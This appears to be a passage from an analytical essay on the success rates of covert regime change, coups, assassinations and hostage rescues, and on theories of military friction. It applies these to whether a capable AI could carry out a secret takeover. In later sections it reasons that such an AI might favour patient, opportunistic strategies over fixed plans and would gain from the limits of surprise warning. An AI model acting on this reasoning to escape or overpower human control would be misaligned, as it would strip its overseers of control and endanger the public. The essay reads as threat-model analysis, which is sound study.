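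In the rescue counts, a mission is a success if it frees some of the hostages. By the PBS guest's figures, nine of the 41 hostages died, which he took to mean that each hostage had about a 20% risk of dying. The families would not call that a success rate of 14 in 19. Attempting a rescue can still be right, since The Hill estimates that hostages who are neither ransomed nor rescued have more than a 60% chance of being killed by their captors.

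### Easy targets and hopeless ones

O'Rourke sorts the covert attempts by purpose. Offensive operations were aimed at a military rival or its allies, which during the Cold War meant the Soviet bloc. Preventive ones were meant to stop a country from joining the rival or becoming a threat later. Hegemonic ones were meant to keep the United States dominant in its own region. Leaving out two operations that Washington called off before they started, her list gives these totals:

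| Purpose | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 23 | 3 | 13% | 5–32% |
| Preventive | 24 | 12 | 50% | 31–69% |
| Hegemonic | 17 | 10 | 59% | 36–78% |

The 39% average therefore fits few of the operations. Attempts against hostile communist governments nearly always failed, while attempts elsewhere succeeded about half the time. Rovner and colleagues note that the United States was most likely to succeed against weak democracies that were its own allies. The base rate can be 13% or 59%, depending on which of these groups is the reference class.

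Thirteen of the 23 entries in the offensive group are programmes that began in 1949 in the Soviet Union and its European satellites, with Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Ukraine and Belarus each listed separately from the Soviet Union as a whole. These were closer to one campaign than to 13 independent experiments, because the same agency supported dissident groups against the same security system each time. Counting them as a single failure raises the overall success rate from 39% to 48%. Treating them as independent also makes the interval around 39% too narrow.

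The success rate depends partly on which operations planners choose to attempt. O'Rourke argues that secrecy moderately lowers the chance of success but dramatically reduces what a government stands to lose, so leaders may decide to try even when failure looks likely. By the same arithmetic as for the Bay of Pigs, a 5% chance is enough if the gain from success would be 20 times the loss from failure. A government that thinks this way will fail often even if it plans well. The 39% rate therefore partly reflects Washington's willingness to attempt operations that would probably fail when it had little to lose.

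Coup plotters face the opposite incentive. Failure often means prison or death, so they have good reason to wait until the odds look favourable. The same dissertation on leadership transitions finds that the expected chance of success affects whether anyone attempts a coup. Attempts are also rare. The 491 in Powell and Thyne's data are spread over more than 12,000 country-years, or about four attempts for every hundred years that a country existed. The 50% success rate applies to moments that plotters chose, and coups launched at random times would succeed much less often.

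Coups also succeed more often in some countries than in others. Up to 2024, plotters had succeeded in 9 of 13 attempts in Haiti and 8 of 12 in Thailand, but in only 7 of 20 in Argentina and none of 13 in Venezuela. If each Venezuelan attempt had been as likely to succeed as to fail, the chance of all 13 failing would have been about one in 8,000. Even allowing for Venezuela being the most extreme of many countries, that is too unlikely to be luck alone, so some governments are much harder to overthrow than others.

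### Attempts that nobody counted

Coup data very likely miss more failures than successes. A successful coup is almost always public because a new ruler appears, whereas a failed plot can leave no trace or end with a few quiet arrests. The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) lists failed coup attempts missing from the Powell and Thyne data but has no section for missing successes. The true success rate is therefore probably a little below 50%, even under Powell and Thyne's definition.

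Unreported conspiracies affect the success rate more than unreported attempts do. The Cline Center's 281 conspiracies include only those that somebody discovered. If another 281 went unreported, the share of all plots that ended in power would fall from 41% to 33%, and the real number of unreported conspiracies could easily be higher. Some conspirators were caught and others gave up. Counting the second group as failures is misleading, because giving up in time is a sensible decision.

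The 54% success rate is the relevant one for plotters deciding whether to launch a coup they have already prepared. The rate is 41% or less when plots are counted from the day the conspirators first talk. The gap between the two figures is a rough measure of the danger of the secret preparatory stage, which accounts that begin with the attack tend to leave out.

For covert regime change, the direction of the bias is harder to guess. O'Rourke's list contains 45 more covert attempts than the largest earlier academic list, which must therefore have had only about 19. Earlier researchers had missed many operations, and some probably remain in closed files. But *Covert Wars, To What End?* (Preble 2019), an essay critical of American interventions, reports her finding that most of the operations did not stay secret. Large failures tend to leak through prisoners, exiles and congressional inquiries,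 so the cases still missing are more likely to be small, such as ineffective payments to a newspaper or party, or quiet successes that both governments preferred not to discuss.

### Whether complexity predicts failure

If operations fail mainly because of compounding, plans with more stages should fail more often. The lists above don't record how many stages a plan had or how many people it needed, so they are only indirect evidence.

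The nearest thing to a direct test is a University of Chicago student thesis, *The Coordination Tradeoff* (Dowgiallo, 2026). Dowgiallo coded how many government agencies took part in each of 66 covert regime-change operations, the same number as in O'Rourke's list when it includes the two that Washington called off. Her regression found that operations with a moderate number of agencies did best, and those with few or many did worse. She argues that extra agencies improve a plan at first by pooling expertise, but that the difficulty of coordinating them eventually outweighs what they add. She supports this with case studies of Operation Mongoose, the covert campaign against Castro that followed the Bay of Pigs, and Operation Blue Bat, the landing of American troops in Lebanon in 1958.

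The explanation is plausible. The Bay of Pigs planners excluded the CIA's own independent analysts, and the Eagle Claw force drew on four services that had hardly trained together. But this is a student's work with only 25 successes, and estimating a curve reliably takes more data than estimating a straight line. The number of agencies also isn't a measure of how many steps a plan has, since one agency can run a plan with a dozen steps and five can share a simple one. Presidents didn't assign agencies at random, and they may bring in more when an operation is large, difficult or already in trouble. In that case, the difficulty would cause both the larger number of agencies and the failure. Her result is best read as a finding about organisation, and it is evidence against complexity only if operations with many agencies usually have intricate plans.

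Simpler kinds of operation do not consistently succeed more often. An assassination can need only one person with a gun, yet assassinations have the lowest success rate in the table. Coups need officers, units and timing, and about half succeed. The obvious reason is that the people attempting them are so different. Coup plotters, as Powell and Thyne define them, already hold positions inside the state, while many assassins are alone and badly equipped.

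The record of overt regime change suggests the same. Rovner and colleagues describe it as the more elaborate method and attribute its higher chance of success to larger forces, long preparation and extensive diplomacy. Four of the six attempts succeeded, but six cases are too few to prove this, and all four successes were against small countries: Lebanon, the Dominican Republic, Grenada and Panama. The two failures were North Korea in 1950 and Libya in 1986. Still, adding parts to an operation can make it more reliable if those parts are reserves rather than further steps that must all go right. The additional helicopters that Eagle Claw lacked would have been reserves of this kind.

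A success rate alone is also consistent with almost any number of stages. A plan succeeds 39% of the time if it has three independent stages that each work 73% of the time, five that each work 83% of the time, or ten that each work 91% of the time. To tell these apart, researchers would have to record the stage at which each failed operation stopped. They would also have to record the stages of successful operations, including those that went wrong and that the operators repaired. Historians have the material to do this for a few dozen cases, but the files on most of the 64 covert operations probably aren't detailed enough.

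### Friction or a strong opponent

An operation can fail because its own parts break down or because the other side is too strong. Both count as friction, but the difference matters when judging planners, because better organisation can fix a breakdown, while the only good choice against an opponent who will win anyway is not to attack. The lists differ in how well they separate these two causes.

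In O'Rourke's data, the opponent's strength seems to explain most of the pattern. The first 18 offensive operations all relied on dissident groups, and all failed. Relying on dissidents may be a bad method, but planners had little choice, because they couldn't rig an election or recruit a disloyal general in a country whose government controlled both. The three successes all came at the end of the 1980s, after weaknesses in the Soviet system had given the United States an opening, so they probably owe more to that change in the opponent than to better planning.

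Experience did not help much either. In the last decade of the Cold War, after more than 30 years of practice, the United States began 16 new covert regime changes, and six succeeded. That rate, 38%, is almost the same as the average for the whole period. If most failures had come from mistakes that planners could learn to avoid, the rate should have risen. The inference is weak, because Washington may have moved on to harder targets, and Ryan Grauer, who reviewed the book for the roundtable, thinks the United States does not seem to have learned much from its failures. But the figures are not evidence that skill was the limiting factor.

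Coup datasets record whether a coup succeeded but not why, so they don't distinguish a coup that failed because a tank battalion took a wrong turn from one that failed because the battalion stayed loyal. The differences between countries suggest that the opponent matters, as it does in the American data. Plotters inside the state start with offices, weapons, soldiers and a good idea of how the government works, and they choose their moment, but they still fail about half the time. People without those advantages should succeed less often.

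Of these operations, assassinations depend most clearly on chance. Jones and Olken wanted to know whether killing a leader changes a country's politics, so they compared countries where an attempt succeeded with countries where one narrowly failed. The comparison is valid only if luck largely decides which attempts succeed. They give the example of Adolf Hitler, who left a Munich beer hall in November 1939 thirteen minutes before a bomb went off near where he had been speaking. The bomber, Georg Elser, had spent months preparing and the device worked as he intended, but he could not have known that Hitler would leave early. The assumption is a strong one, since a skilled marksman presumably succeeds more often than a frightened student, but it seems reasonable for attempts that got as far as a shot or an explosion. Better planning would therefore improve the odds of any single attempt only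 slightly, and making several attempts would improve the overall odds more.

The number of rescues counted is small, but people usually know why a rescue failed. The guest on PBS said that either the hostage has moved since the last report or the captors kill him in the fighting. The three failed rescues of 2014 include examples of both. In July, American commandos raided a site in Syria for the journalists James Foley and Steven Sotloff, whose captors had moved them shortly before. In November, a team looking for the photojournalist Luke Somers in Yemen found only Yemeni hostages in a cave. In December, during a second attempt to free Somers, one of the captors reportedly saw the team approaching the building, and they had time to kill the hostages.

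No machines failed in any of the three, which is one sign of how much American special operations had improved since 1980. The Hoover Institution credits part of the improvement to Special Operations Command, created in 1987, which ended the coordination problems between the services. Hoover lists successful rescues in Iraq, Somalia and Afghanistan and off the Somali coast between 2003 and 2012. A list of successes cannot show how much the success rate improved, but it does suggest that better organisation removed much of the friction on the American side. The remaining friction came from what the captors did, and from reports about them that were true when sent but out of date by the time the helicopters landed.

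## Theories of why friction persists

Watts, a retired Air Force officer who led part of the official American study of air power in the 1991 Gulf War, thinks that failures like those of the 2014 rescues will never go away. Because nobody can collect evidence from future wars, he argues indirectly that friction is a structural feature of combat, drawing on economics, evolutionary biology, the history of surprise attacks and the mathematics of unstable systems.

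Watts was answering enthusiasts for new sensors and computers, and he had human commanders in mind. Some of his arguments would hold for any mind, but others depend on the weaknesses of people and their institutions, so they do not apply fully to an AI planner.

### Knowledge that nobody can gather

Watts takes his economic argument from Friedrich Hayek, a critic of central planning. Hayek held that an economy runs on facts about tastes, costs and local opportunities that are scattered among millions of people. Market prices let people respond to these facts without learning them, whereas a planning office would have to collect them. It can't, because much of what a person knows comes to mind only when he faces a particular task, and other facts depend on choices people have not yet made.

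According to Watts, commanders face the same difficulty because the knowledge they need is scattered, partly unspoken and constantly changing. The unspoken part is what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, such as the ability to recognise a friend's face without being able to explain how. Aircrew who have flown together for years have this kind of knowledge about how the others will react in an emergency.

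Watts uses an example from biology to illustrate facts that do not exist yet. Mitochondrial Eve is the most recent woman from whom everyone alive descends through an unbroken line of mothers. Nobody could have identified her in her lifetime, however much they knew, because her status depended on which other family lines later died out. Military results can also depend on later events. Whether the 1991 war had done enough damage to Iraq's Republican Guard remained in dispute until those units threatened Kuwait again in 1994.

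Some of these obstacles would hinder an AI less than others. Watts grants that technology may gather more of the scattered facts. Polanyi's example of tacit knowledge, recognising faces, is less convincing now that computers can learn to do it without anyone writing down the rules. But they need many examples to train on. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) points out that most of AI's impressive successes come from the commercial world, and that AI depends on data while war is full of fog and friction. An AI attempting something unprecedented in secret would have few examples to learn from. No mind can know choices that people have not yet made, although an able one might estimate the odds of each choice more accurately.

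Hayek was also criticising people who wanted to direct a whole economy. Plotters need to know far less than that, at least until they succeed and have to run a country.

### Tired people

Watts's argument from evolution is simpler. Human bodies and brains evolved under conditions very different from modern war, and they limit how much anyone can perceive, decide and endure. The historian Douglas Southall Freeman wrote that Confederate soldiers "could stand almost anything for four days" and nearly always cracked on the fifth. Watts sees the same limit in the exhausted American commanders who began to lose track of their units at the end of the 1991 ground war. Stress also narrows the senses, and the first effect on fighter pilots in combat tends to be that they stop hearing their colleagues.

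Two armies are weak evidence for a four-day rule, and Watts notes that forces have kept going for longer when people got enough sleep. But tired and frightened people clearly make mistakes. Watts writes that this limit lasts only "so long as we remain human", so it does not apply to a machine. A computer also takes time to process what it receives, but its limits may differ from human ones.

Elkus pointed out that an AI without a body would still depend on people for physical work. Its drivers and technicians would get as tired as anyone else's. The AI would not need sleep and could schedule sensible shifts for them, but it could not remove their fear.

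### Surprise despite good information

Watts relies on Roberta Wohlstetter's standard study of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. American codebreakers were reading Japan's most secret diplomatic messages, and the embassy in Tokyo was sending home excellent analysis. Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans lacked only the date, a list of targets and a correct estimate of Japanese desperation and daring. But the useful reports were mixed in with a mass of irrelevant ones, earlier false alarms had dulled people's reactions, and officials paid most attention to whatever fitted their expectations.

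News of the attack on Pearl Harbor reached Manila nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft struck there, but the American commanders were still unprepared. They knew that Japan's large carriers were busy with the Pearl Harbor attack, but wrongly believed that Japanese fighters could not reach the Philippines from Formosa. In 1990 Kuwait's leaders received secret American photographs of Iraqi troops massing on their border, but the day before the invasion they still thought Saddam Hussein was bluffing.

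A better reasoner would have avoided some of this. It might have questioned the estimate of the fighter's range and taken the photographs more seriously. Often, though, the evidence itself is too weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack comes on one day in 1,000, and that warning signs appear before 90% of attacks but also on 1% of ordinary days. When the signs appear, the chance of an attack is

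$P = \dfrac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 8\%$

Only about 8% of alarms are correct. Perfect reasoning would do no better, because it can use only the information in the signs. Defenders need better signs, but an enemy can make even those misleading by changing his mind at the last moment. Watts reports that the Arab states probably did so in May 1973, which made their attack on Israel that October harder to foresee.

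Watts claims that surprise and friction have the same causes, so anyone who thinks one is insoluble must think the other is too. This claim is too strong, because the cracked nut that disabled a helicopter on the way to Desert One had nothing to do with reading an enemy's intentions.

The argument also supports the AI sceptics less than it seems to. In a takeover the AI would be the attacker, so it would benefit if governments can't reliably prevent surprise. Watts himself holds that combat depends on the difference between the two sides' friction, so showing that friction will always exist does not show which side will suffer more from it.

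### Small causes, large effects

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to such a mind, which could see the future as clearly as the past. Watts argues mathematically that no real mind could come close to this, because of how errors grow in some systems.

In a linear system, effects are proportional to their causes, and the whole is the sum of its parts. Nonlinear systems break one or both of these rules. Some of them are also chaotic, like the weather, so that small errors grow quickly even though the system follows exact laws. Watts illustrates this with a rule that anyone can try on a calculator:

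$x_{n+1} = k\,x_n(1 - x_n)$

The calculation starts with a value between 0 and 1 and puts each result back into the formula. With *k* = 2, the result settles at 0.5 wherever it starts. With *k* = 4, the starting values 0.200 and 0.201 lead to similar results for six steps (0.97 and 0.99 at the sixth), but by the ninth the results are 0.96 and 0.45.

How far ahead can anyone forecast such a system? Suppose that errors double every day. If the first measurement is wrong by *ε* and the forecast stops being useful once it is wrong by *Δ*, the forecast lasts

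$T = \log_2 \dfrac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$ days.

If the error in a storm forecast doubles every day, a forecaster who knows the storm's position to within a kilometre can predict it to within 100 kilometres for about 6.6 days. Measuring a thousand times more finely, to within a metre, adds only about ten days, because $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$. Another thousandfold improvement, to within a millimetre, adds ten more.

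Heninger and Johnson described this limit, which applies to any mind. How much it matters depends on how fast errors double. If they doubled once a year, the same thousandfold improvement would extend forecasts by ten years. Watts does not estimate the rate for wars, and it would be hard to measure for a coup or a negotiation.

His best evidence that combat can be chaotic is a simple computer model from 1991 by James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa of the RAND Corporation. Two armies, Red and Blue, wear each other down step by step. Each calls for reinforcements when its losses or the ratio of forces passes a threshold, and withdraws at another. When Blue starts with 830 troops, it wins against up to 2,696 Red troops and loses against more, as expected. When Blue starts with 500, Red can win with as few as 884 troops and lose with as many as 1,623, and the winner changes repeatedly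 in between. This happened because the armies' decisions depended on how the battle was going. When the researchers fixed the reinforcements in advance, the erratic results generally disappeared.

Dewar and his colleagues warned readers not to assume that real battles behave like the model. Watts still finds the result suggestive because scientists have found chaos in many physical systems, from electronic circuits to ecology. In the researchers' tests, which went up to 1,800 Red troops, Red won every battle it started with more than 1,623. A commander who can't predict the results at intermediate troop levels can avoid the problem by bringing more soldiers. The spare helicopters at Desert One served the same purpose.

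### Clausewitz and the three magnets

Beyerchen (1992) argues in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* that Clausewitz saw war as nonlinear long before the mathematics existed. Clausewitz wrote that a theory of war must hover between the hatred of the people, the chances that an army and its commander face, and the policy of the government, like an object suspended between three magnets. A pendulum hanging over three equal magnets swings irregularly for a long time before it stops. It obeys Newton's laws throughout, but nobody can make it follow the same path twice, because the slightest difference in how it is released changes its path. An observer can predict the sort of motion but not the path.

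The opponent makes this worse. Clausewitz compared war to a wrestling match, and Beyerchen points out that wrestlers get into positions that neither could hold without the other's weight. War therefore cannot be split into one side's plan and the other side's reply. Clausewitz wrote that "the very nature of interaction is bound to make it unpredictable."

Beyerchen finds two meanings of friction in Clausewitz. One is resistance, which drains an army's energy as rubbing drains a machine's. The other is what engineers call noise, the garbling of orders as they pass down the chain of command and of reports as they pass up. Training and standard procedures counter noise, much as repeating a message helps on a bad telephone line. An AI that directed copies of itself might have little garbling between them, but it would still have to make itself understood by the people it employed.

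The French mathematician Henri Poincaré distinguished three kinds of chance, and Beyerchen finds something like each of them in *On War*:

- Many small causes add up to a result that statistics can describe. A planner who knows how often engines fail can allow for this.
- A cause too small to notice grows into a large effect. No planner can foresee this for long.
- Events that people had treated as separate affect each other. An abler planner would catch more of these, as it could consider more connections at once. At Desert One, for instance, somebody might have asked what radio silence would mean in a dust cloud.

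Beyerchen is careful not to claim that Clausewitz anticipated chaos theory. *War Is the Storm* (2022), an article in the US Naval War College Review, goes further and puts complexity at the core of Clausewitz's theory of war. Both may read Clausewitz well, but that isn't evidence that he was right about war. Neither a pendulum nor a wrestling match shows how quickly small errors grow in a real campaign. Clausewitz also compared war to a game of cards, in which the better player can't be sure of winning any one hand but usually wins over an evening.

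### Steering without forecasting

People often manage things they can't predict. Nobody can say which way a broomstick standing on its end will fall, but a child can keep it upright by watching it and moving her hand. Engineers call this feedback control, which means measuring the error, correcting it, and measuring again.

When errors grow by doubling, frequent correction limits them better than precise measurement does. Suppose again that errors double daily and that the instruments are accurate to one kilometre. Someone who measures and corrects every day stays within two kilometres of the intended course indefinitely. The error can reach eight kilometres if they correct every three days, and 128 if they correct once a week. A forecaster whose instruments are a thousand times more accurate, but who makes no corrections, is more than 100 kilometres out within 17 days.

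Beyerchen accepts that control theory works for nonlinear systems that are stable enough, and notes that Clausewitz wanted commanders to find or create conditions in which they could rely on the outcome. Engineers have also controlled unstable systems, such as some modern fighter aircraft that would crash if computers did not adjust their controls many times a second.

Feedback works only if the planner can see the error and has the time and means to correct it. Beyerchen credits Clausewitz with the insight that organisations are always slower than the events they try to control. An AI might decide in seconds, but its lorries would take as long as anyone's to arrive, and its human helpers might not answer until morning. Secrecy also removes feedback, as when the helicopter crews could not use their radios. The opponent makes corrections too. In the RAND model, decisions made in response to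 the battle caused the erratic results, so feedback can create instability as well as correct it.

The argument from chaos therefore counts most against a plan whose stages must happen in a fixed order, in secret, and with no chance to check on progress. It counts much less against a patient agent that takes opportunities as they arise and can wait after a setback. The published AI takeover stories mostly describe fixed plans, but a capable AI might prefer the patient approach.

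### Lifting the fog

Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the mid-1990s, became the best-known advocate of the opposite view and later wrote a book about it, *Lifting the Fog of War*. He wanted to link sensors, commanders and precision weapons in a single network, so that American forces could see the whole battlefield and strike before the enemy could respond. Watts quotes some officers of the period who expected future commanders to "see and understand everything on a battlefield", and a Washington policy centre that predicted information of "near-perfect clarity and accuracy", decisions in minutes or seconds, and an enemy left blind.

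Watts replies that people under stress can absorb only so much, that some information will always be out of reach, and that small differences between a force's picture of events and reality will grow. The first point is weakest against an AI, which might read every report as it arrived. He is more persuasive on deception, because the more a force relies on its digital picture, the more an enemy gains by falsifying it. He also observes that a pilot may see a missile coming and have no time to avoid it. Similarly, a commander whose sensors showed everything could still run short of fuel.

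Watts claims more than his arguments support. He concludes that friction will persist "more or less undiminished", yet he admits that no general measure of friction exists. He makes a strong case that nobody can eliminate friction, but a much weaker one that nobody can greatly reduce it, and the AI argument depends on that stronger claim. He also writes that anyone who disagrees would have to overthrow nonlinear dynamics, Darwin and Gödel's theorems on the limits of mathematical proof, but none of these predicts how often a pump will fail or how many messages will go astray.

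Nikolas Gardner argues in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* that technology can reduce the friction caused by uncertainty and human weakness but also brings uncertainties of its own. Carlson and Gurantz (2022), in *Clausewitz in Space*, count reliance on complex technology as one of four sources of friction in military space operations, alongside the space environment and the difficulties of manoeuvring spacecraft and gathering intelligence in space. *1+1 ≠ 2*, an essay on military technology, uses the term "digital friction" for what happens when carefully engineered systems meet battlefield conditions that their designers did not expect. Hughes (2020), in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*, warns against believing optimists who expect networked sensors and AI to provide unprecedented awareness of the battlefield.

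Gardner's position is the most plausible of the three, partly because he claims the least. He leaves open whether the reductions in friction outweigh the additions, which only trials and experience can settle. He expects friction to last as long as humans are involved in war, but doesn't say what would happen if they were not.

### Machines in command

Around the beginning of 2023, Military Strategy Magazine published an article by Baptiste Alloui-Cros arguing that AI would not change the nature of war, and a reply by Compagnoni. According to Compagnoni, Alloui-Cros gave three reasons: AI is a tool that speeds up war but can't make complex decisions, it has human biases and exists to solve human problems, and people will always have a choice about the course of a war. Compagnoni thought this was probably right for the systems of the time, but he asked about an artificial general intelligence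 (a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can) that had become superintelligent and conscious.

Such a machine might fight what Clausewitz called "war by algebra", in which the two sides settle the war by comparing their strengths, without a battle. Clausewitz thought human passion ruled this out. Compagnoni suggests that two machine commanders might calculate the likely outcome, agree on it, and then each destroy its own forces accordingly.

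The suggestion is open to objections from the theories of friction that Compagnoni means to overcome. Each commander would have good reason to hide its weaknesses and exaggerate its strengths, so neither could trust the figures they would have to agree on. If small differences can decide a battle, the commanders could agree at most on the odds, and a side with a 30% chance of winning might prefer to fight. Compagnoni acknowledges that a human opponent might refuse to behave rationally and so force the machine to use violence.

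Compagnoni expects that such a machine would face almost no friction. This is reasonable where friction comes from tired, slow or frightened commanders, but wrong for anything that behaves like the weather, because even much better measurements would let the machine predict only some days further ahead.

Three other writers are closer to Alloui-Cros. Hoffman, a former Marine officer at the US National Defense University, expects war to remain full of friction even if more intelligent machines take part. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that analytical predictions and algorithmic patterns cannot determine the outcome of a war. That is probably true, but a planner only needs better odds than the opponent. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (July 2022) argues that AI can't reliably help people to understand a strategic situation, let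 alone replace them. It is based on the systems of that time, so it is a poor guide to later ones.

### What cognitive ability can reach

None of these writers sorts friction into the five sources used here, so the entries below are inferences from their arguments. A dash means the theory barely covers that source.

| Theory | Missing information | Unpredictable events | Physical breakdown | Human and organisational limits | Opponent's reaction |
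|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed information (Hayek, Watts) | Partly | No | – | Slightly | No, where he has yet to decide |
| Evolved human limits (Watts) | – | – | – | No, while people do the work | – |
| Strategic surprise (Wohlstetter, Watts) | Partly | – | – | Partly | No |
| Nonlinearity (Watts, Beyerchen) | Slightly | No | – | Partly, with training | No |
| Lifting the fog (Owens) | Nearly all | – | – | Partly | Partly, by acting faster |
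| Technology cuts both ways (Gardner) | Partly | Some new ones appear | – | Partly | – |
| Superintelligent commander (Compagnoni) | Nearly all | Mostly, by adjusting at once | – | Nearly all | Mostly |

Owens and Gardner wrote about equipment, and a cleverer planner would need similar equipment to gain the same benefit. The theorists who say no one can foresee chance events or an opponent's undecided choices have the stronger argument, because their reasons apply to any mind.

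Physical breakdown gets little attention in any of these theories, although it caused two of the Eagle Claw force's three helicopter losses. Planners also have better figures on breakdowns than on any other source of friction, because maintenance crews record them.

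## Military tests of whether better information helps

Militaries have tried to measure how much better information helps, mostly by giving it to one side and counting the results. Air combat provides the cleanest numbers because a fight involves few people, lasts minutes and has a clear winner. Watts collects many of these numbers in the book where he predicts that friction will not diminish, and some of them are evidence against his prediction.

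### Pilots who never saw their attacker

The American pilot Mark Hubbard thought that 90% of the fighters lost in the Second World War never saw who hit them. Erich Hartmann, the German pilot with the most kills of the war (352), put the figure at 80%. These are the impressions of successful pilots, but data from the Vietnam War are similar. Analysts reconstructed 112 air fights from December 1971 to January 1973 in which at least one aircraft went down. In 81% of the American and North Vietnamese losses, the crew did not know of the attack or noticed it too late to react.

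These crews lacked what pilots call situation awareness, an accurate picture of where everyone in the fight is, what they are doing and where they will be in a moment. A pilot without it faces the fog of war on a scale of a few miles. Watts concludes that poor situation awareness caused four out of five losses.

The 81% alone does not prove that, because it covers only the crews who lost. Let *u* be the share of all crews in such fights who were unaware at the critical moment. An unaware crew's risk of being shot down, relative to an aware crew's, is then

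$R = \dfrac{0.81/u}{0.19/(1-u)}$

If 40% of crews were unaware, they ran 6.4 times the risk that aware crews did, but if 81% were unaware, awareness made no difference. The 81% figure is hard to believe, but combat records cannot rule it out because nobody reconstructed the fights without losses.

### Three trials of hardware and awareness

Trials can do better, since the testers know about every crew and can change one condition at a time. The American military ran three large programmes:

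| Trial | Place and date | Engagements | Sorties | What the testers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMVAL | Nevada range, late 1970s | 540 | 1,800 | Five heat-seeking missile designs, number of aircraft |
| ACEVAL | Nevada range, late 1970s | 360 | 1,488 | Number of aircraft on each side, help from ground radar controllers |
| AMRAAM evaluation | Flight simulators, from 1981 | Over 1,200 | About 10,000 | Number of aircraft, rules for firing at targets out of sight |

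In the ACEVAL tests in Nevada, F-15s and F-14s flew against F-5Es, smaller fighters that stood in for the Soviet MiG-21. The larger fighters also had a radar-guided missile, and the tests' designers expected equipment to decide any fight in which pilots fired it from beyond visual range. But Lieutenant Colonel Dvorchak, who worked on the data, concluded that small advantages in missiles tended to disappear as opponents adapted, and that in ACEVAL the interactions between people influenced the results five times as much as the number of aircraft or the help from the ground.

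Others read the same data as evidence for the advantage of better hardware. The rules had also required pilots to identify a target by eye before firing, which wasted much of the value of a long-range missile. The simulator trial dropped that rule in half of its standard engagements and gave one side the AMRAAM, a new radar-guided missile. The trial's crews came from ordinary squadrons. Situation awareness was again "the single most important factor affecting engagement outcomes". The side with the better missile still had the better exchange ratio overall (enemy aircraft shot down for each one lost), but the outcome of a single fight usually depended on small differences in who had noticed what.

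A factor will seem less important if the testers varied it little, so a trial of five similar missiles will make the choice of missile seem unimportant. Judgments about awareness may also be circular, because an analyst who knows that a pilot was shot down may easily conclude that he had lost track of the fight. The trials are therefore good evidence that modest hardware advantages do not decide individual fights, but weaker evidence of how much awareness matters.

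### Why larger fights go wrong

Before a group of pilots fire, they have to decide who will attack whom, which they call sorting. Two pilots facing two opponents can do this by radio, but it is much harder with four on each side, because each pilot is also flying violent manoeuvres, working a radar and dodging missiles. In the Towering Inferno, as pilots nicknamed one four-against-four practice fight during ACEVAL, all eight aircraft were counted as shot down within 1 minute and 52 seconds. The F-15 and F-14 side had left two opponents untargeted at the start. Billy Sparks, a Vietnam veteran who helped to run or analyse all these programmes, said he had never seen perfect sorting in fights of that size or larger.

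A simple model explains part of this. Suppose that each of *n* pilots picks one of *n* opponents at random, without knowing what his colleagues have picked. The chance that every opponent has someone attacking him is

$P = \dfrac{n!}{n^n}$

If each pilot picks a target at random, the chance that they all pick different ones is 50% for two against two, 9% for four against four and 0.2% for eight against eight. Real pilots do better because they agree on rules beforehand. Pilots in the model fail because they don't know their colleagues' choices, not because they are stupid or badly trained, and a cleverer pilot would lack the same information.

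A data link can supply that fact. The Joint Tactical Information Distribution System (JTIDS), which carries the Link 16 message network, shows friendly and hostile aircraft on a screen in each cockpit, along with the targets the others have chosen. According to Watts, F-15s with the link beat F-15s without it by four to one or better, even though both sides had the same kind of radar aircraft helping them. RAND's *Network Centric Operations Case Study* covers more than 12,000 sorties flown with the link or with voice radio only, and reports an almost threefold increase in effectiveness with the link. AFCEA, a military communications association, describes a British squadron that went from at best drawing with F-15Cs to beating them by about four to one.

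Watts and RAND may be describing some of the same flights, so these may not be three independent results. The British pilots also changed their tactics when they got the link, so the link may not explain all of their improvement. Still, this is probably the strongest evidence that better information removes friction, since both sides in the F-15 trials flew the same aircraft. If two forces are otherwise equal, a four-to-one ratio means the better-informed side loses 75% fewer aircraft for each one it shoots down, and a threefold gain would mean 67% fewer.

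Watts accepts the result but argues that it would not last. If both sides had the link, the advantage would return to the pilots who made better use of their screens, and their mental abilities would be the same as before. That is a fair point about which side would win, but a poor reason to expect undiminished friction, because both sides would make fewer sorting mistakes.

### The Gulf War of 1991

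In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had an enormous advantage in information. It flew over 68,000 armed sorties in 43 days, while Iraq flew fewer than 1,000. Iraq lost 33 aircraft in air combat and is thought to have shot down one. F-15Cs accounted for 28 of the 33 without a loss, a better record than in any of the trials, presumably because the Iraqi pilots were weaker than the Americans who played the enemy in the trials.

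The clearest gain came on the night of 30 January. Saddam Hussein assumed his troops could move safely in the dark. A radar aircraft detected at least two brigades driving south through eastern Kuwait, and air attacks stopped them before they reached the Saudi border.

Coalition crews still met plenty of friction. Low cloud over Baghdad spoiled more than half of the planned F-117 stealth bomber attacks on the second and third nights. Bad weather cancelled all F-117 attacks on 25 February, the second day of the ground offensive, and the chief air planner called weather his "number-one problem". Some bombers turned back on the third day because they could not find their refuelling tankers. After three days, commanders ordered most aircraft to fly higher to avoid Iraqi guns. Until the ground offensive began, F-16 pilots dropping unguided bombs from that height struggled to hit anything as small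 as a bridge. Better information would have done little about clouds or guns, but it should have helped crews find their tankers.

The coalition also wanted to destroy Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, but lacked the information it needed. In 1981 Israeli aircraft had bombed Osirak, a reactor that could have produced plutonium. Iraq responded by switching to enriched uranium, which it tried to produce by three methods at once. It scattered and disguised the buildings and used decoys. By the last days of the war the coalition had identified fewer than half of the sites. Bombing interrupted the work but did not destroy the programme, and international inspectors pieced together its extent afterwards.

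If an attacker knows of a share *k* of the sites and destroys a share *d* of the ones it knows, the share destroyed is

$D = k \times d$

With half the sites known, doubling *d* from 40% to 80% raises the total from 20% to 40%. Extra sorties cannot raise it above 50%. The same limit would apply to AI software that helps commanders choose targets faster, unless it also found sites that human analysts had missed.

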